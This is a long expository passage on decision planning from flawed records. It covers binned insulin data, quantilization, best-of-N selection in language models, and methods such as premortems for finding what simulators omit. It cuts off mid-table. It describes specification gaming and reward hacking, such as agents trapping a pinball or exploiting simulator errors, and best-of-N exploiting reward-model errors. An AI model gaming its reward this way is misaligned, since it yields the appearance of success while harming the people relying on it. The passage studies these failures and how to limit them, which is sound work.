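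Binning records into time windows can make cause and effect appear reversed. If a nurse measures high blood sugar at 2:10 and raises the insulin dose at 2:24, both events fall in the window from 2:00 to 3:00. Pairing the dose with the average blood sugar in that window would give the planner measurements from after the decision, including the effects of the insulin. To avoid this, researchers pair each dose with measurements from the previous window. But then the high reading at 2:10 appears to come after the dose, as if the extra insulin had raised blood sugar.

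Frost and colleagues counted such reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. They looked for high readings followed by a larger dose, and low readings followed by a smaller dose or none. More than 70% of these pairs fell into a single window, which reversed their order, and wider windows reversed more of them. The median delay between a high reading and the increase in insulin was 14 minutes, so even a one-hour window usually contained both. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

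To measure the harm, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept in place of animal tests. They used 18 of its 30 virtual patients for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test. A simulated doctor, competent but deliberately imperfect, adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They recorded 10 million steps of this treatment and prepared the same records in four ways: with the original timing, with a separate decision every ten minutes, in two-hour windows and in four-hour windows.

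The researchers trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each. Behavioral cloning copies the doctor. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on the doctor while staying close to actions in the records. The researchers then tested the trained policies on the virtual patients to compare predicted results with actual ones.

With the original timing, both Q-learning methods did substantially better than the simulated doctor. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on the original records. Results with two-hour windows fell in between but still did not beat the doctor. The ten-minute version did better than either set of windows, but only implicit Q-learning beat the doctor, and only modestly. A policy trained on that version relies on corrections every ten minutes, which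 is dangerous if a dose then runs for two hours.

Frost and colleagues' evaluation did not reveal the failure. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model on the records to predict a policy's total reward. The predictions were reasonably accurate for policies trained on the original or ten-minute records, but for policies trained on binned records, the predicted totals were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the real ones. A hospital with only the binned records would have predicted a large improvement over its doctors and might have started a trial with a policy that was worse than they were.

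The likely reason is that the evaluation model learned from the same binned records as the policies, including the reversals, so it overrated the same actions. As with the two identical straight lines in Bastani and colleagues' example, one model confirmed the other because both had the same fault.

Conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, failed along with the others. It heavily penalizes actions that are rare in the records, but binning produces many false combinations of condition and action that look well supported. In the convoy example, suppose a clerk filed each coast-road trip under the next day's weather. Some flood trips would count as normal ones, and the average for normal conditions would be wrong. With 400 trips on file, the penalty would still be only 2 pallets, because it shrinks as records accumulate, even if they are distorted.

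The study set decision times at random, regardless of the patient's condition, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Its simulator was also simpler than a hospital, which may have exaggerated the harm from binning. It tested no method with a learned simulator, so it offers no direct evidence about MOPO or MOReL, though neither could detect that events were in the wrong order. The reversals in real insulin records do not depend on the simulator.

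Keeping the original times was the remedy that worked. The planner records how long each decision lasted, adds up the reward over that period, and discounts later rewards according to how much time actually passed. Where a hospital has only binned records, researchers can at least train with several window lengths and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, as the OVISS result did with two-hour steps, the doctor should be told that the recommendation depends on the window length.

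### What a clinician should see

A doctor who reads "start vasopressin, expected survival 75%" can't tell whether the figure comes from twenty patients or two thousand. In the invented case below, the planner finds 400 past patients in a similar condition, and the low estimate is two standard errors below the recorded average.

| | Norepinephrine alone | Add vasopressin now |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past patients | 380 | 20 |
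| Survived | 62% | 75% |
| Low estimate | 57% | 56% |

Vasopressin is better by 13 points on the averages, but norepinephrine alone is better by one point on the low estimates. A planner that displayed only one of these rows would give the doctor a clear recommendation that the records do not support. The number of patients explains why the two rows disagree, so the doctor should see all three figures for each treatment.

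Here the planner should abstain, telling the doctor that the records are not enough to decide and leaving the decision to them. The hospital needs to set the rule for abstaining in advance. It might require that the low estimate for a change in treatment exceed the recorded average for the usual treatment. Vasopressin fails that test because its low estimate for survival is 56%, while the average for the usual treatment is 62%. If survival with vasopressin stayed at 75%, records from about 50 patients who received it would be enough for it to pass.

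The planner should also give its reason for abstaining. In Lee and colleagues' study, the policy deferred to doctors when the choice seemed to make little difference. In the vasopressin example, the choice might matter a great deal, but too few patients have had the drug to tell. A doctor who saw only "no recommendation" could easily mistake this lack of data for a sign that either option was reasonable.

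The word "similar" also needs explaining, because the planner can compare patients only on what the records contain. Murray and colleagues warn that a model may treat different situations as the same when it lacks the information to separate them. The 20 patients who got vasopressin may have had more attentive doctors, or infections that were easier to treat, and a penalty for small numbers doesn't correct for that. The display should list the main factors used in the comparison and the important ones that were missing, and show whether the estimate comes only from past records or from a trial.

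The main objection to pessimism is that it favors whatever doctors already do. A better treatment that few patients have had will keep a low estimate, so the planner will not recommend it and there will still be few records of its use. That caution is usually right for an individual patient, but a treatment whose average is high and whose low estimate is far below that average is a good candidate for the hospital to test in a randomized trial. The trial would supply the missing records, and assigning the drug at random would help keep differences between patients that the old records leave out from biasing the comparison.

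## Quantilization: limiting how hard the planner searches

Pessimism lowers a plan's score where the planner detects thin evidence, but it did not correct for the errors in the distorted insulin records because there were plenty of them to learn from. Quantilization limits the harm from errors that nobody has found. The planner picks at random among the better plans that competent people would choose, which limits how far its choices can differ from theirs.

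Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety, proposed quantilization in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The planner starts with a trusted set of plans and their probabilities, called the base distribution, usually drawn from what competent people have chosen. It ranks these plans by simulated score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one plan at random from that fraction. At q = 1, it imitates people. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer that always picks the highest-scoring plan in the base distribution.

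The 520 past trips can serve as the convoy's base distribution. Dispatchers took the coast road on 77% of them, rail on 19%, the river on 3% and the mountain pass on 1%. With q = 0.1, the planner keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of this distribution. The pass scores highest and contributes its full 1 percentage point, the river contributes its full 3, and rail contributes 6 of its 19. Scaled up to 100%, this gives a 60% chance of rail, 30% of the river, 10% of the pass and no chance of the coast road.

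Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Then

- Q(a) = D(a)/q if the plan ranks above the cutoff,
- Q(a) = the remaining probability if the plan is at the cutoff,
- Q(a) = 0 if the plan ranks below it.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version of the definition in which plans tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

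### The guarantee

A quantilizer picks any given plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. For plans above the cutoff, it multiplies the base probability by exactly 1/q. For the plan at the cutoff, it multiplies by at most 1/q, because only part of that plan's base probability may be needed to fill the top fraction q.

Now let h(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, meaning the amount by which it turns out worse than its score. If no hidden cost is negative, then

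Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] h(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Taylor's work, gives this factor as 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. The limit holds no matter which plans have the hidden costs.

Suppose that stalled trucks, which the simulator ignores, cost the pass an average of 60 pallets. The other three scores are correct.

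| Strategy | Coast road | Rail | River | Pass | Average score | Average delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 77% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| q = 0.5 | 54% | 38% | 6% | 2% | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| q = 0.23 | 0% | 83% | 13% | 4% | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| q = 0.1 | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 86.3 | 80.3 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.0 | 35.0 |

Quantilization avoids the maximizer's disaster but improves only slightly on imitating the dispatchers. At the best setting, q = 0.23, it delivers 1.8 more pallets than imitation, and at q = 0.1 it delivers slightly fewer. Someone who knew about the stalled trucks would always choose the river and deliver 88 pallets.

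To use the guarantee, the planner needs an upper limit on the base distribution's average hidden cost. This is easier to estimate than the hidden cost of one unusual plan, because people have carried out the base plans. *Another view of quantilizers* describes the simulator's score as an estimate that is accurate on average over the base distribution. Such an estimate can still be far too high for a rare plan, because rare plans hardly affect the average. In the convoy example, a backtest over all past trips would show an average shortfall of 0.6 pallets, even though the pass falls short by 60.

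Records are less informative about rare disasters. If dispatchers have made 520 trips without losing a convoy, the chance of losing one could still be nearly 0.6% per trip, at 95% confidence. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that to nearly 6%. To show with the same confidence that the risk at this setting is below one in a thousand, the planner would need about 30,000 past trips without a loss.

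### When quantilization has the best guarantee

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee if hidden errors can only make plans worse than their scores. Let r be the largest factor by which a strategy multiplies any plan's base probability, and let k be the base distribution's average hidden cost. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on the plan whose probability is multiplied by r, so the strategy's expected hidden cost is r × k. For a given r, the strategy with the highest average score is the quantilizer with q = 1/r, which gives the top-ranked plans r times their base probability until the probabilities add up to 1.

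A strategy that might choose a plan outside the base distribution has no guarantee, because that plan could do any amount of hidden harm without changing the average harm across the base distribution. The planner therefore can't invent a plan that no competent person would consider, even an excellent one.

The random draw also improves the guarantee. A planner that always picks the same plan multiplies that plan's probability by 1/D(a). For rail the factor is 1/0.19, or 5.3, so with k = 0.6 the planner can guarantee 80.8 pallets, while the quantilizer with the same factor guarantees 82.1. The difference is small with four routes, but with a million possible plans, each rare, any fixed choice could have an enormous factor. Carey points out that methods that maximize a weighted sum of a plan's score and its similarity to human choices have the same problem, since they too settle on a single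 plan.

The result still holds if plans can turn out better than their scores, as long as there is a limit, g, on how much better. The guarantee then becomes

expected result ≥ expected score − k/q − g × (1 − q)/q.

Hidden gains weaken the guarantee because they can mask losses in the average over past trips. Suppose the coast road, rail and the river each deliver 0.2 pallets more than scored. An average shortfall of 0.6 pallets is then consistent with a loss of about 80 pallets on the pass instead of 60, and the expected hidden loss at q = 0.1 rises from 6 pallets to 7.8. At that q, each additional pallet of possible hidden gain weakens the guarantee by nine pallets.

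Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under other assumptions. Here L is the largest possible hidden loss.

| Possible hidden effect | Best strategy | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss, gains up to g | Quantilizer | Its average score − k/q − g(1 − q)/q |
| Losses up to L, any gain | Maximizer or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Top score − L, or base average score − k |
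| Any loss, any gain | Imitation | Base average score − k |

Suppose no route can fall short by more than 60 pallets, but hidden gains have no limit. With k = 0.6, the maximizer guarantees 35 pallets and imitation guarantees 80.6. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 26.3, less than either, because it never uses the coast road. A hidden gain of about 17 pallets there would be enough to offset, in the past average, losses of 60 on all three other routes. If losses have no limit either, this kind of offset can be arbitrarily large, so only imitation has a guarantee.

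A planner should therefore quantilize only if it has good reason to think ordinary plans don't do much better than their scores. It can check this by backtesting each common plan. A hidden gain of 17 pallets would be easy to detect in the data from the 400 trips on the coast road.

### Experiments with three games

Carey tested quantilization on three control tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. The base distributions came from 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball.

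| Task | What raised the score | What the designer wanted | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game points | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers learned to copy only the recordings in the top fraction q by score. They beat the optimizers on the true goal in all three tasks, but did not consistently beat a system that imitated all the recordings. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but larger values of q brought no substantial gain. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines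 on these tasks is more positive than these results.

Video Pinball was also the only task that met the condition for the guarantee, since trapping the ball could only lower the true result. The guarantee assumes the planner can draw from the exact distribution, but these systems had to learn it from samples. Setting q = 0.01 leaves about 38 recordings in Hopper and only 4 in Video Pinball, so a shortage of examples may have contributed to the poor result.

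A planner that already has a list of complete plans avoids this learning problem. It can draw n plans from the base distribution, keep the k with the highest scores, and pick one of those at random. A plan with base probability D(a) appears n × D(a) times on average among the draws, and the planner picks each copy with probability at most 1/k. The planner therefore picks that plan with probability at most n/k times D(a), the same limit as for an exact quantilizer with q = k/n. Carey notes that Nikhil Mishra and colleagues independently developed quantilization in 2017 to plan with a learned model of the world.

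### Best-of-N sampling in language models

Language model developers widely use best-of-N sampling, a close relative of quantilization. The language model writes N responses, a reward model (a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is the procedure above with n = N and k = 1, so no response is more than N times as likely as it would be under the language model alone.

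*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact distribution of the responses best-of-N picks. If u is a response's percentile by score, from 0 to 1, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1), which reaches N only at the top. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same maximum but applies it to every response above the cutoff. With N = 10, best-of-N picks a response at the 91st percentile on average, and the quantilizer picks one at the 95th. In the convoy example, best-of-10 delivers 80.0 pallets on average and the quantilizer delivers 80.3. With N = 100, best-of-N picks the pass 63% of the time, and its average falls to 54 pallets.

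A score that works well on ordinary responses can still lead to a bad choice under this kind of selection. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses.

| Response | Base probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score correctly ranks A above B, and together these make up 98% of responses, but a maximizer picks C, the worst response. Average quality is 0.74 for the base distribution, 0.88 for a quantilizer with q = 0.5, and 0.4 for the maximizer. Mild selection helps a lot here because the score ranks the common responses correctly.

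As N grows, true quality often rises and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as N increases. Their method finds the best N from a sample of responses with both scores and true quality ratings. In one test, the score was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about N = 50, a tuned version of best-of-N that sometimes picked lower-scoring responses achieved about 10% higher true quality than the ordinary version. A convoy planner could rarely use this method, because it would need the actual results of many plans.

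Best-of-N with a well-chosen N can be hard to beat. Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that it can fall short of the best possible average quality, and proposed a version that penalizes large departures from the base distribution. But Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, observe that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than that version in practice. They prove that well-tuned best-of-N achieves the best possible win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the chosen response to a reference response. This requires a reward model that rarely misorders pairs of typical responses. Too large an N still leads to bad choices, so they propose another version whose performance does not decline as N grows.

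Win rate is a poor measure for high-stakes plans because it ignores the size of a loss. If the pass delivers 95 pallets on nine days out of ten and 10 on the other, and another route always delivers 88, the pass wins on 90% of days. But it averages only 86.5 pallets a day, and a town may run out of food on the day when only 10 arrive.

Yu, Wu and Block combined best-of-N with pessimism in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so the system subtracts a multiple of the error from each response's score. The adjusted score is much like a lower confidence bound. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a small language model wrote 512 responses to each problem.

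| Selection by | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On school mathematics, the penalty raised accuracy by almost 10 points at N = 512. But selecting by the score alone reached 79.3% at its best N, so a developer who knew to stop there could have had most of that gain without the penalty. On the two unfamiliar sets of problems, ignoring the score and picking the most typical response worked best. This fits Carey's finding that imitation has the better guarantee when nothing limits the score's errors. Part of the improvement may also come from formatting. In an example Yu and colleagues analyze, the penalty rejected a long wrong answer that also lacked the required format, which a much simpler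 check could have caught.

### How small to make q

In the convoy table, the average score rises from 81.2 to 95, increasing each time q falls, while the number of pallets delivered peaks at 82.4 and then collapses. A developer who saw only the scores would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

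How much a small q helps depends on how common extreme errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied scores that are the sum of a plan's true value and an independent error. They considered choosing at random among all plans that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error has light enough tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen plans rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has much heavier tails than the true value, the average true value falls back to that of the base distribution, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error rather than an excellent plan.

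They also showed that a common alternative to quantilization, penalizing a policy's KL divergence from a base model, fails in the heavy-tailed case. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which the policy changes each probability. It can stay small even when the policy makes a rare plan far more likely. Raising one plan's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred multiplies it by 10,000 but gives a divergence of only 0.08, compared with 1.4 for best-of-10. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would never multiply a plan's probability by more than 10.

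Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models in 2024, and both appeared to have light-tailed scores, so the heavy-tailed case was a warning about future systems. Heavy tails may be more relevant to physical simulators. Carey cites simulated swimmers that gained free energy from errors in how the simulator calculated collisions, and a fault like that can produce an enormous score. Limiting the range of possible scores removes the heavy tail. A convoy planner, for example, can at least reject any score above the number of pallets loaded.

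Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about imperfectly specified goals in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable system that fully optimizes such a goal does worse than one that acts without any information, but limited optimization close to a safe base policy can do better. Their theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

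A planner can choose q by comparing the gain in score with the largest hidden cost that the base distribution could plausibly have. In the convoy example, moving from imitation to q = 0.23 raises the average score by 3.85 pallets and adds at most 3.35 × k to the expected hidden cost, where k is the average number of pallets by which ordinary trips fall short of their scores. The move therefore improves the guarantee if k is less than about 1.15.

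### A crisis without a trusted base

Quantilization works best for decisions that people have made many times. A new kind of crisis may have no record of competent choices. Dispatchers' usual routes could all be bad during an earthquake, and the small hidden harm measured on normal days would be a poor guide to the harm on that day. A limit of ten times the base distribution's hidden harm is useless if that harm is already unacceptable. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on which base distribution is chosen.

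Experienced people could write plans for the crisis. Twenty plans from twenty dispatchers would be enough for q = 0.25, where the planner draws from the top five, but at q = 0.05 it would always pick the highest-scoring plan. A generative model trained on past plans could supply many more. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model a natural way to build a quantilizer. But someone would have to check that the model still proposes what competent people would do in a situation missing from its training data, and experienced people would be the best judges.

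Even an ordinary base distribution can be imprecise about rare plans. Only 4 of the 520 trips used the pass, so its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%. An exact quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then pick the pass between 2% and 20% of the time.

### Repeated choices

The guarantee covers only a single draw. If a plan contains five decisions and the planner quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1, a particular combination of choices can be 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. If the hidden harm from each decision doesn't depend on the others, the total expected harm is still at most ten times the base distribution's, because the harms add up. That limit can fail when harm comes from a combination of choices. For example, dispatchers may sometimes run down the fuel reserve at one depot, which does no harm while the other four are full. If doing so is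 efficient at every depot, the planner could run down all five reserves and leave the whole region without fuel.

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Ranking complete plans and drawing once keeps the factor at 10. If the five decisions have to be separate, setting q to 0.63 for each keeps the combined factor near 10, since 0.63⁵ is about 0.1, but it allows very little selection at each step.

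A plan can also leave later decisions to another system. Dispatchers might commonly plan to "let the routing software choose the fastest roads each morning", and that software could be a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* notes that nothing in particular leads a quantilizer to build systems that also quantilize. The base distribution offers some protection if people seldom delegate this way.

### Offering a shortlist instead of one random plan

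A random choice is hard to justify to the people affected by it. If a convoy gets stuck on the pass and a town goes without food, "the planner drew this route by chance" is a poor explanation, especially when rail was available. The planner could publish the base distribution, the value of q and the method of drawing in advance, so others can check that nobody tampered with the draw. But this wouldn't show the town why the pass was a good choice.

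The planner could instead draw several plans from the quantilizer and let a person choose among them. The person can then give a reason for the decision and use knowledge that the simulator lacks. But the guarantee becomes weaker. With m independent draws, the chance that plan a appears on the list is at most m × Q(a), and Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. However the person chooses, the probability of ending up with plan a is therefore at most

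(m/q) × D(a).

When a person chooses among m draws, the limit on expected hidden cost rises from 1/q to m/q times that of the base distribution. With three draws at q = 0.1, the limit is 30 times instead of 10. How close the expected hidden cost comes to this limit depends on how the person chooses. In the convoy example, a commander might pick from three draws in the following ways.

| Commander's choice | Chance of the pass | Average delivered |
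|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 80.3 |
| Highest score | 27% | 72.8 |
| Highest score, avoiding the pass if possible | 0.1% | 86.6 |

A commander who knows about the stalled trucks does much better than the quantilizer alone, but one who just follows the scores does much worse. The shortlist is therefore worth offering only to someone who can judge the plans independently of the simulator. To keep the overall factor at 10 with a list of three, the planner can set q to 0.3.

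The planner also has to allow repeats. At q = 0.1 only rail, the river and the pass can be drawn, so a planner that kept drawing until it had three different routes would always list the pass. A commander who followed the scores would then choose the pass every time, 100 times as often as the dispatchers did and far above the limit of 30. If the draws are rail, rail and river, the planner should list only rail and the river. Rerunning the planner because the list looks disappointing also adds to m, so the record of the decision should include every draw.

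## Listing what the simulator leaves out, with cases from defense

When a commander chose from the quantilizer's shortlist, the result depended on whether the commander knew about the stalled trucks, which the simulator leaves out. The stalled trucks are an unmodeled contingency, an event or mechanism that could change a plan's outcome but is missing from the simulator. Rerunning the simulator will never reveal such contingencies, so people have to look for them. Military staffs have long done this, partly because their enemies look for them too.

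### Sorting the factors

A planner can start by sorting everything that might affect the result into three groups.

| Group | Convoy examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Varied from run to run | Breakdowns, loading times, floods, fuel supply | Report the range of values tried |
| Held fixed | Number of trucks, stock at the depot, bridge weight limits | Change the value, rerun, and see whether the ranking changes |
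| Known but omitted | Landslides, trucks blocking each other, ambushes | Ask people to estimate the effect |

Fixed factors need care because a single number in a settings file looks like a fact. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a guide that the research organization RAND wrote for the US Army, gives the example of a statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks. The statement sounds like a fact but is a judgment, because analysts had to measure indirectly. The figure for the depot's stock may likewise be last month's count. If the ranking of routes stays the same for every plausible stock level, nobody needs to discuss the figure further.

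The simulator's developers can name some of what it omits, because they chose to leave those things out. Incident reports reveal other omissions. If drivers have reported a landslide on the pass and the simulator can't generate one, landslides belong in the third group.

### Assumptions the plan can't survive without

A plan also depends on things that are not in the simulator's settings. RAND developed assumption-based planning to find them, starting from a finished plan instead of a forecast. An assumption here is a statement about the future that underlies the plan. It is important if the plan would have to change significantly were the statement false. Dewar later called these important assumptions "load-bearing" in his book *Assumption-Based Planning*. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers. Assumptions that are both load-bearing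 and vulnerable cause the worst surprises.

A written plan usually states some of its assumptions. To find the others, Dewar and colleagues look for choices in the plan and ask what would make each one right. Stressing offensive operations counts as a choice because an army could sensibly do the opposite, while training excellent soldiers does not, because no army would set out to train bad ones. In the convoy's plan, "send all the trucks over the pass in one column" is a choice that makes sense only if the other trucks can get around one that breaks down.

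RAND applied the method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine and agreed with the draft's writers on 23 assumptions. Eight were implicit, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective. To find events that might overturn the assumptions, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army's job had become. The questions revealed which changes the experts considered plausible, without requiring anyone to predict what would happen. RAND then matched these changes with the assumptions and arrived at four pairs to study in detail. One paired the effectiveness of long-range weapons with a breakthrough in weapons technology.

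The evidence that this improves plans is mostly anecdotal. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that following one plan over time can't prove the method works without a competing plan made in parallel. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised to hear this and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. The method identified the assumption that failed, but the case does not show that the company did better as a result.

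### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

For each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption, the staff prepares a warning sign and two kinds of action.

| | Purpose | If the plan assumes the pass stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Warn that the assumption is weakening | Rain at the pass exceeds 60 millimeters in a day |
| Shaping action | Make failure less likely | Send engineers to clear the drains above the road |
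| Hedging action | Prepare for failure | Store fuel at the junction with the coast road |

Dewar illustrates the difference with the example of an unreliable car. Repairing it before a dinner date is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's car is a hedging action.

A good signpost is hard to misread. Dewar and colleagues recount how the oil company Shell considered building an expensive platform for North Sea gas. Shell was assuming stable gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet gas and oil. Its planners worked out which politicians and economists might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1985, Gorbachev brought one of the listed economists to Moscow, which was a much clearer signpost than a general sense that relations were improving.

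US joint doctrine lets military planners treat something unproven as true when they can't continue planning without it. They record it as an assumption, assign people to find out whether it is true, and revisit it as reports come in. For assumptions that might fail, they can prepare a branch, which is an alternative built into the main plan. The convoy's branch might be "if the pass closes, return to the junction and take the coast road." A branch also needs a decision point, the last time or place at which the commander can still choose it. For the convoy, that point comes before the trucks enter the single-lane stretch, so a rain warning must arrive by then to be useful.

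### Premortems

A premortem is a meeting in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized it in 2007. The leader presents the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. For the convoy, the leader might say that only ten pallets arrived. Each person then writes down reasons independently, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have read them all, and the leader uses the reasons to strengthen the plan.

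In *The premortem*, Collins reviews the research and finds it thin. The best-known result comes from a 1989 experiment in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when told to imagine it had already happened. The experimenters counted the reasons but did not judge their quality. In a 2010 study of 178 students assessing a pandemic plan, imagining failure reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks.

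In a 2016 experiment, teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel rated the quality of their answers without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. They also found more of the serious problems that planners had missed in the real project behind the scenario.

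Better evidence comes from *Improving Planning*, a thesis in which teams of Army cadets (52 in all) carried out their plans in six timed field exercises. Teams that used a premortem committed fewer fouls and fixated less than teams that used the standard military evaluation, and they took no longer. The thesis found less difference between a premortem and asking for the worst case. One experiment found no significant difference in the number of reasons produced, while in another the premortem produced more.

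But people who find problems don't always act on them. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, tested 2,345 people making predictions or pursuing personal goals. Those who did premortems became less confident, but they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather, and did no more than other participants to improve their results. In Roose, Lehman and Veinott's *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), ten teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their game might fail. Many of the reasons involved excessive complexity, but few teams simplified their designs.

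A premortem therefore seems better for adding to a list than for changing a plan. Because participants tend to blame outside events, the convoy's leader can ask separately for mistakes by the staff. A landslide and a decision to send every truck in one column could explain the same failure, but the staff can fix the second before departure.

### Asking others to defeat the plan

The people who wrote a plan tend to share its assumptions, so an independent team should also try to defeat it. For the convoy, the team would receive the full plan and look for a plausible way to keep deliveries below 80 pallets. It should be allowed to use events that the simulator leaves out, and it should not report to the people who wrote the plan. Dewar and colleagues suggest that finding a plan's assumptions requires people who know the organization well, but that outsiders may be better at imagining what could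 overturn them.

The US military is also trying AI for this work. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced a prototype contract with Scale AI for a system called Thunderforge. According to the unit's release, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the system will support planning with language models, simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming". Several AI agents criticize a war plan from different military specialties and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a repost of an IEEE Spectrum report. US Indo-Pacific Command tried parts of the system in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The contractor claims 36% faster planning, but that doesn't show whether the agents found the right weaknesses.

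Asking a language model which assumptions its recommendation depends on may not be enough. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with forecasts. It defined a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree, and whose answer could change the conclusion. For 59 college basketball games, a model read scouting reports and predicted the cruxes. The researchers then generated nine forecasts of each game and compared them in pairs to extract the actual cruxes.

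They pooled both lists, grouped questions with the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained questions from both. On average, only 13% of the groups did, compared with the roughly 39% expected if the two lists had been indistinguishable. The result was similar for 15 public events, such as a possible airline bankruptcy, although the model made those predictions without the search results that the forecasts used.

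A planner built on a language model should therefore make its recommendation many times and compare the reasons. The number of runs matters, since five of the nine basketball forecasts contained only 61% of the cruxes found across all nine. The study covered forecasts by fairly small models, so the figures may differ for plans. Like comparing several simulators, this method misses any assumption that all the runs share, such as that trucks can pass each other, though a human team can still find it.

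### Which entries could change the decision

These methods can produce dozens of entries, and most of them will not affect the choice of route. A break-even probability helps identify the ones that could. It is how likely an event must be for two plans to have the same expected result.

Suppose a landslide would cut deliveries over the pass from 95 pallets to 10 but leave the coast road at 80. If the landslide's chance is p, the pass delivers 95 − 85p on average. It is better than the coast road only while

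95 − 85p > 80, or p < 15/85, which is about 18%.

In general, the break-even probability is

lead / (lead + deficit),

where the lead is the plan's advantage if the event doesn't happen, and the deficit is its disadvantage if it does. Here the lead is 15 pallets and the deficit is 70.

The user now only has to judge whether the chance of a landslide is above or below 18%. The four past trips over the pass are too few to settle this. Even if there was no landslide on any of them, the chance per trip could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. It would take 16 trips without a landslide to show, at the same confidence, that the chance is below 18%.

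The threshold depends on the alternative and on the accuracy of the scores. The pass is better than the river, which delivers 88 pallets, only if the chance of a landslide is below 7/85, or about 8%. The pass's score of 95 is probably inflated, too. With the corrected scores from the earlier shrinkage example, 83 for the pass and 80 for the coast road, the threshold for preferring the pass to the coast road falls from 18% to about 4%. An inflated score therefore makes a plan look safer against omitted events than it is.

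The staff can use the thresholds to rank its list. In the next table, the staff has considered each event alone and estimated a range for its chance.

| Omitted event | Pass delivers | Coast road delivers | Coast road better above | Staff's range |
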